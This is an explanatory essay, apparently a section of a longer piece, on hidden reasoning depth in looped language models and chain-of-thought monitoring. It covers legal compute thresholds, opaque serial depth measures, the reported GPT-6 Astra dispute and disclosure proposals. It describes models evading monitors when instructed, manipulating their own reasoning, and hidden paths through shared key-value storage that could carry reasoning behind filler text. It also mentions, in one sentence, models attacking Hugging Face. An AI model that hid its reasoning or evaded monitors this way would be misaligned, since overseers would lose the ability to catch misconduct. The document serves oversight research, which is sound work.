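SB 53, as signed in September 2025, counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and also counts training computation. Neither total includes the operations a finished model performs for its users. The computation used to write text during reinforcement learning counts, whether or not the text helps, but a model can write ten times as much after release without moving closer to either threshold.

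Looping makes it easy to get the training count wrong. Take a model with the same proportions as the earlier example but 100 times as many weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

- Counting its 400 billion stored weights once gives 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, below the 10²⁶ threshold.
- Counting every use gives 1.6 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. This is the number of operations it actually took.
- An ordinary model that predicts text equally well would need about 8.0 × 10²⁵, if φ = 0.46 held at this scale.

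An outsider who knew only the number of stored weights would wrongly conclude that the law exempts the looped model. Under a correct count, the law would cover the looped model but exempt an ordinary model of similar ability. The example may matter in practice, since *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) repeats press reports that GPT-6 Astra is looped.

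A legal threshold, unlike a fitted trend, doesn't adjust when the relation between compute and capability changes. Kaplan revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that this count includes training after pretraining. A reply to that post notes that the largest models may still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

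Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, without singling out better use of depth. Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, though compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning would remain important. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, that reduction would offset about 15 months of progress.

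## What hidden depth means for oversight

Idle depth is mainly a problem for forecasters. Depth that a model does use is a greater concern for people who supervise AI systems, because they can't read the reasoning that happens there. OpenAI and other companies run monitors, often other language models, that read an agent's chain of thought and flag signs of misconduct, but these monitors can only catch reasoning that appears in the text.

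### Why long reasoning has to reach the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, explains why much of a model's reasoning should appear in its chain of thought. In an ordinary transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model must write some intermediate results in the text. The most severe risks, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning of this sort.

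More depth per token weakens the argument. Suppose a task takes 300 consecutive steps. A model that can perform 100 steps per token needs at least three passes, so it must write at least two intermediate results. With 150 steps per token it must write only one, and with 300 it can answer without writing anything first.

Even for long tasks, the argument shows only that something must appear in the text. The written part might be hard to understand or might be the harmless part of a harmful plan. On tasks that fit into one pass, a monitor depends on the model's tendency to write its reasoning down anyway. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* treats this tendency as less robust but still useful. Reasoning text also doesn't prove that the model needed it, as the performative reasoning described earlier shows.

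### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the argument a numerical measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. Counting layers would be simpler, but it isn't clear what counts as one layer. For example, attention involves more consecutive operations than a single multiplication, and a normalization step may or may not count as a separate layer.

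They therefore break the model down into basic operations, each of which either combines two numbers or applies a simple function to one. Independent operations can happen at the same time, so only the longest path counts. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function. That makes 2 operations in sequence.
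2. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them in pairs (2) and applies a function (1), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), which makes 3.

The total is 9, although the network has only three layers.

Strictly, a model's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that gives the same outputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace almost any computation with a few steps. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the depth, and the model's own code describes one. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers treated the input and output tokens as readable and calculated the longest path between them.

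| Model | Bound, by hand | At the maximum text length | Automated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Text length has little effect, since doubling it adds only 20 operations to the largest model's 11,662. A program computes the automated bounds from the model's code in seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take hours. The automated bounds are about 28 percent higher than those calculated by hand because the program misses some simplifications.

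The same program gave a bound of only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with about as many active weights as Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that such models have less opaque depth. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which explains part of the difference, but its bound per layer is also lower, at about 146 operations compared with 235.

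Other designs remove the limit that written tokens impose on opaque depth. Some experimental models feed their last internal state back into the first layer instead of writing a token, so their opaque depth grows with each step. A memory that stores internal states across conversations makes the depth unlimited, since each conversation can build on hidden computation from the one before.

All of these figures depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone, and whether training pushed the step to resemble human writing. They admit both checks require judgment. A readable step is also only a snapshot of the computation and may not explain how the model reached that point.

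### Redwood Research's version

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tried to settle that judgment in advance. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and call their measure NLS depth. It counts a step as readable under four conditions:

1. Pretraining on material that people understand, such as text or code, taught the model to produce such material at that step.
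2. Virtually all the tokens available there got their meaning from that training or have a meaning that people assigned. Raw internal states don't qualify, and neither do new tokens without a human meaning.
3. Developers haven't modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal states.
4. The training signal never passes backwards through the step from later ones.

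A developer can check these conditions before training a model, when the design is still easy to change. But NLS depth does not reflect later changes in the text, so it stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns the model's chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation and want companies to report the measure alongside direct tests of how much the text reveals.

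For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the state vector and S is the number of tokens in the text. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. In a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations.

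| Design | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 5,160 |
| 120 separate layers, or 60 layers looped twice | 10,320 |
| 60 layers looped 20 times | 103,200 |
| 60 layers, with the last state fed back 1,000 times instead of writing | 5,160,000 |

A model that writes its reasoning in ordinary words stays at the first figure no matter how much it writes, because each token restarts the count. The same is true if it stores notes as text or exchanges written messages with other agents.

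Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They regard DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high score as a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long chains of very small operations. Their figures aren't comparable with the Gemma bounds above, because the two methods allow different basic operations. For models with secret designs, they recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's.

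### What a model could do and what it does

Both measures give an upper limit on hidden sequential work, and a model may do far less. Huginn, for example, solved no more word problems with 256 loops than with 8 when it didn't write out its reasoning. A loop that never changes the state adds nothing to a model's true depth, since a circuit without it would give the same outputs. The bounds still count that loop because they depend on the architecture, not on what the weights do.

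The ceiling still matters, because tests of use apply only to one set of weights on the tasks in the test, and further training can change the weights. After Gan and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro to answer immediately, it needed its extra loops to solve the longer chains of liars and truth-tellers. But a Llama model that Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned on arithmetic used its depth much as before.

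A low ceiling is therefore reassuring regardless of training, as long as the architecture stays the same. A high ceiling with little sign of use is reassuring only until the next round of training, so testers would have to repeat their tests after each round.

### GPT-6 Astra

The public dispute about hidden depth began in the first days of September 2026, when The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used recurrent depth, another name for looping.

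Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that he called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny the use of recurrent depth.

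When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests, in which a second model reads some of what Astra produced and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The score reflects both how many real cases the monitor catches and how many other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

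At most lengths, Astra's chain of thought gave the monitor less information than a chain of the same length from Sol, though the gap narrowed for longer chains. Much of the overall decline from Sol to Astra came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did somewhat better than they had with Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra evades some monitors more successfully than Sol when testers instruct it to.

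Astra can also do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on mathematics problems, against 3.6 for Sol, but warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. (The outside estimate of 15 to 40 minutes mentioned earlier, from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, covers a wider set of tasks.)

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring "is progressively diminishing". The essay gives three reasons, none of which is looping:

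1. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free of training pressure.
2. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
3. Better pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning.

The parts of this story differ in how well the public evidence supports them.

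| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Astra loops some of its layers | Press reports. Kahn's paraphrase of OpenAI researchers' replies implies limited use, but the statements quoted there don't confirm it |
| Its depth is at most about twice GPT-4's | OpenAI's statement, which outsiders can't check because both designs are secret |
| Its chain of thought reveals less than Sol's | OpenAI's published tests |
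| It can do more without writing | Tests by OpenAI and the UK institute, the latter possibly inflated |
| Looping caused the decline in monitorability | None that settles it |

### Critics and defenders

Before Pachocki's reply, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood measure, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that written reasoning had been one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

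Several experts Kahn cites worried more about the precedent than about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

The main point in OpenAI's defense is that total depth matters more than whether layers repeat. By the measures above, 60 layers looped twice are no more opaque than 120 separate layers. Sheffield and colleagues accept this but note that a looped model is easier to make much deeper. A developer can add loops without adding weights, and in some models without retraining.

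How many loops companies will use probably depends on how much they gain. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computation. The comparisons at equal computation described earlier found much smaller reductions or none, and the developers who ran them mostly stopped at two loops. Running more loops than a model was trained for has also tended to help little or make answers worse. Companies therefore seem unlikely to race to hundreds of loops for now, though a better training method could change that.

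### Why looping can't take the blame yet

OpenAI's denials differ in scope. The system card says the company is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its own chain of thought. Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 percent of medium-length chains, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. That statement doesn't cover the fall in monitorability, which is how much Astra's reasoning reveals. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, made a broader denial. He attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

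*Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes Korbak, argues that greater intelligence can't be the whole explanation. The author would have expected a model of Astra's general ability to have a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, not 30. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, but Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. These are good reasons to think that something else changed, but they don't identify looping as the cause, and the 30-minute figure may be too high.

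A depth increase could be large enough to matter. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol, whose depth is secret. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. By the estimate given earlier, each doubling of the time horizon goes with 1.3 times as many layers, so an increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about 2.3 times the depth. But that estimate is uncertain, and a repeated layer probably helps less than a new one.

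The evidence on controllability points more towards training than architecture. OpenAI saw controllability rise during reinforcement learning, and a model normally keeps the same architecture throughout that stage. Looping might still have made the training more effective.

The explanations also overlap. Looping could be part of what makes a model more capable without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI would then see the effect as greater intelligence. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train two models on the same data with the same methods, one with looping and one without, and run the same monitoring tests on both. OpenAI has published no such comparison for Astra. Sheffield and colleagues, writing after the release, call the cause unclear but say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. The measurements apply only to the version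 that OpenAI tested, so later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra need their own.

### When loops share stored states

The number of loops per token limits hidden depth only if information can't pass from a late loop at one token to an early loop at the next. Normally it can't, because each loop reads only the keys and values that the same loop stored for earlier tokens. Storing a separate set for each loop takes a lot of memory, which developers can reduce by letting loops share storage.

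Geiping and colleagues describe such a scheme for Huginn. Suppose a model runs 10 loops but has only five storage slots per token. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites loop 2, and so on. While the model is writing, a hidden path can develop like this:

1. At the first token, the model runs all 10 loops. The slot for loop 1 now holds the keys and values from loop 6.
2. At the second token, loop 1 reads that slot, so it starts with information that has already been through five loops.
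3. By loop 6 of the second token, the information has been through five more, and the model stores it in the same slot for the third token to read.

Each new token adds five loops to the longest hidden path. After 1,000 tokens, the path is about 5,000 loops long, although the model runs at most 10 loops on any one token. The text it writes could be filler, because the stored states carry the intermediate results. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that the NLS depth of this design grows in proportion to the length of the text.

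The experiments described earlier show that looped models can sometimes keep their accuracy when loops share stored states, but not that the models use the path this sharing creates. A model that has never trained with such a path has had no chance to learn to reason through it, though further training could teach it to.

LatentMathBench's creator suspects that Astra uses this kind of route. Pachocki's statement would rule it out if "the depth of the computation graph" refers to a whole answer. If the phrase refers only to a single token, the statement has no bearing on sharing.

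### Reading each loop as a record for monitors

Some looped models could give monitors extra information. Ouro can predict the next token after every loop, so a developer could log these predictions and show them to the monitor along with the chain of thought. If the top prediction was "delete" after loop 2 and "archive" after the last loop, the monitor could flag that token for a closer look.

One forum user who tried this with Ouro-2.6B reported that the output was the same after every loop for over 95 percent of tokens, and suggested highlighting only the rest. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that would leave fewer than 50 to check. Olszowiec and colleagues' figures for Ouro and similar models, given earlier, imply at least 110 to 240. Either way, the method takes little work and reduces the number of tokens to check.

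The same user noted that many of the changes affected only the phrasing, and that seeing what changed doesn't explain why. Tokens whose predictions don't change are a bigger concern, because each loop passes its whole state of thousands of numbers to the next, and the predicted word reflects only part of that state. In the riddle about the boot-shaped country, Ouro's middle loops contained "Italy", but only a specially fitted lens could find it. A model could likewise prepare something for a later token while its prediction for the current one stays the same.

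For this reason, logging the predictions doesn't lower a model's opaque serial depth. The reasoning can continue without passing through the logged word, whereas in an ordinary transformer it has to pass through a written token to get back to the bottom layer. The log could also lose its value if developers trained the model to make these predictions look harmless. OpenAI avoids supervising the chain of thought because of a similar risk.

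A looped model with readable loop ends may be easier to monitor than an ordinary model of the same depth, whose middle layers are subject to all the lens failures described earlier. It is probably harder to monitor than a shallower model that has to write out its reasoning. A developer could measure the log's benefit by running the same monitor on known cases with and without the log, and comparing how many the monitor catches at the same false-alarm rate.

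### What a developer would need to disclose

Outsiders can't judge a model's hidden depth from a statement that it is small. They would need at least the following:

1. The longest hidden path over a whole answer, as a multiple of a public model's depth, with the method of counting.
2. The number of loops in training and in use, including the maximum, and whether anyone can raise it after release.
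3. Every route by which internal states can pass between tokens, loops, conversations or agents without becoming text, including shared keys and values.
4. Any tokens without a human meaning, any training signal that passes back through written tokens, and any training on the outputs of a model with greater hidden depth.
5. Results without written reasoning at several loop counts, to show how much of the depth the model uses.
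6. Monitoring tests before and after reinforcement learning and, where possible, on a matched model without loops.

The first four items would let outsiders calculate the ceiling without learning the model's weights or training data. OpenAI has published monitoring results for the finished Astra model, but the only depth comparison it has published is with GPT-4, whose own depth is not public.
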